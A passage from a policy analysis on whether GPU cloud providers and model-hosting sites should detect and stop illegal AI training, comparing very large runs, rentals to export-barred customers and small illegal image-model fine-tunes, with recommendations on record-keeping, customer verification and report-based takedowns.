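The archive depended on relatively few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. The operator of a site that stores finished models can read their names and descriptions, look at their sample pictures, and remove a file without stopping anyone's lawful training. Duties on such operators would therefore avoid some of the problems of policing GPUs, but they would miss models that people keep to themselves.

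The processors also severely restricted lawful users. Civitai's ban covered every depiction of a real person, including innocent pictures and pictures of private individuals who may have consented. No court found the ban necessary, and users could not appeal to the payment companies. The civil-liberties groups worry most about suppliers like these, which have enough power to change a whole industry.

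### The premises in each case

| Premise | Very large run | Large rental to a barred customer | Small illegal fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training needs rented GPUs | Partly true: OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, but Google and Meta own their hardware. | Mostly true: export rules limit what the customer can buy, so renting is an important alternative. | False: a gaming computer is enough. |
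| The provider can find out | Mostly true: bills and readings reveal the size and type of the work, but not what the model can do. | Partly true: ownership checks catch simple cases, but resellers and shell companies hide others. | Mostly false: on a plain GPU instance, the run looks like a lawful one. |
| It can stop the training without harming many lawful customers | Mostly true: there are few such customers, so staff can look into each case. | Mostly true: the provider can refuse the order before work begins, though the rule also blocks harmless projects. | False without a specific report: about a thousand lawful jobs would raise the same flag for each unlawful one. |
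| The customer cannot easily train elsewhere | Mostly true: few providers have enough linked GPUs. | Partly true: Chinese clouds and smuggled chips are available but limited. | False: hundreds of hosts would take the job. |
| A private company is a fit judge, at an acceptable cost to privacy | Partly true: it can measure the run without reading files, but it may have a financial stake in the customer. | Mostly true: the government defines who is barred, and the provider checks business records. | False: it would have to read private files and judge the customer's purpose. |

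For very large runs, the evidence supports requiring providers to keep records, check the customer's declaration and report any serious mismatch to a regulator. Providers should also have to stop a run when the regulator lawfully orders them to. The law would need to cover companies that train on their own hardware too, or developers would have a reason to stop renting.

To prevent large rentals to barred customers, it makes more sense to require providers to verify customers and their owners than to require them to monitor training, because these rentals are forbidden whatever the model does. Providers should have to keep verifying customers after they sign up.

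A general duty to search plain GPU instances for small illegal fine-tunes would be hard to justify. Providers of these instances could reasonably be required to act on a specific, credible report by stopping the machine, saving the account records and informing the police. This would not prevent many offences, but it would affect few innocent people and might help identify the offender.

The case for requiring checks is stronger when the provider runs the training itself, as in managed fine-tuning. The provider already handles the customer's pictures in readable form, so comparing them with a list of known CSAM would cost little, and staff could review any match before closing an account. Skilled offenders would switch to a plain GPU instance, but the check might still catch careless ones. In the United States, however, a law requiring the comparison could give defendants a new argument for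 excluding the evidence. Congress might do better to leave scanning voluntary and pay for shared tools that small hosts could use.
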